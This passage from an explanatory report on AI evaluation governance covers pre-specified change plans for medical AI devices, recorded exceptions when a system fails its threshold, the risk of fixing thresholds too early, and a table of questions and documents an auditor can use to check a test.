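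One of the agency's fictional examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for family doctors. Under its plan, the manufacturer may extend the software to new smartphones if their cameras meet a set specification and performance does not decline. It would have to apply again to use thermal cameras or to offer the software directly to patients. A welfare office could write a similar plan that allows it to retrain its tool every quarter and move the operating threshold between 68 and 74, provided it tests the tool each time. The plan would not allow it to use the tool for housing benefit.

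*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity requirements as the original, and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

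These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one, and more than half of those 28 were in radiology. Some manufacturers may not have intended to make changes, while others may have found a plan too much work. It is too early to say whether devices with plans perform better.

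### Recorded exceptions

Sometimes an organisation will have good reason to use a system that has failed its test. Suppose the benefit-claims tool finds 155 of 200 frauds on its second attempt, five short of the threshold, while a backlog is delaying everyone's payments. The director might allow the tool in one region for three months, with a second officer reading each flagged file.

As with a public waiver, the fail stays on the record, and the next version still has to reach 80%. The office should record how far the tool fell short, why it can't wait, who approved the exception and what extra safeguards apply. It should record an end date too, because without one the exception becomes the new threshold. The office should also count its exceptions. If a third of its systems need one, either the thresholds are unrealistic or the managers aren't taking them seriously.

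### Do fixed thresholds lock in early ignorance?

People set a threshold before testing, when they know least about the system. They may choose a metric that turns out to measure the wrong thing. xAI's honesty test, for example, counted role-play as lying. A team that sticks to a threshold on such a metric could reject a good system or spend months improving a meaningless number.

Fixing a plan in advance can delay useful improvements. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict a crisis. The authorised plan didn't cover prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer the feature. Patients might benefit from having it sooner, but the plan contained no method for testing predictions, and a surprising result especially needs a fresh test.

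Pre-specification still allows thresholds to change, so most of the objection doesn't apply to it. COMPare added two outcomes at the end of its own study, one to allow comparison with the earlier review and the other because some editors had raised a new point. The paper declared both additions, which counts as correct reporting under COMPare's rules. A team can also explore freely on development data before it writes the record, and report unexpected findings separately from the pass or fail result.

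Where knowledge changes quickly, the record should apply only for a short time. METR's template has developers review their framework at least once a year and keep a changelog, though six months might suit a new kind of model better. The organisation can then still update its thresholds, but it can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask for documents before explanations, because a team that believes in its system can explain almost anything. Comparing a plan with a report is tedious but fairly reliable. COMPare published all its coding for others to challenge, and reports only two known errors among 756 discrepancies. The questions below draw partly on those the FDA suggests to manufacturers.

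| Question | Documents that answer it |
|---|---|
| When did the organisation set the threshold, and what had the system scored by then? | Dated threshold record, development logs |
| Why this level, and not five points higher or lower? | Written justification, results for the alternatives |
| Is the system in use the one the testers examined, at the same operating threshold? | Version and settings logs from the test and from live use |
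| How many tests did anyone run, and what were the other results? | Log of test runs, bills for labelling and computing |
| Does every case in the test set have a result? | List of cases, with each exclusion and its reason |
| Who could see the correct answers, and when? | Access log for the test set |
| Who chose the groups, and how did each one do? | Threshold record, full results by group |
| What changed after the first results, and would the system have passed under the old rules? | Change log, results under both versions |
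| Who chose and paid the tester, and could the tester publish a fail? | Contract with the tester |
| Who approved each exception, and when does it end? | Register of exceptions |
| Do staff use the system only for its declared purpose? | Records of use, complaints and appeals |
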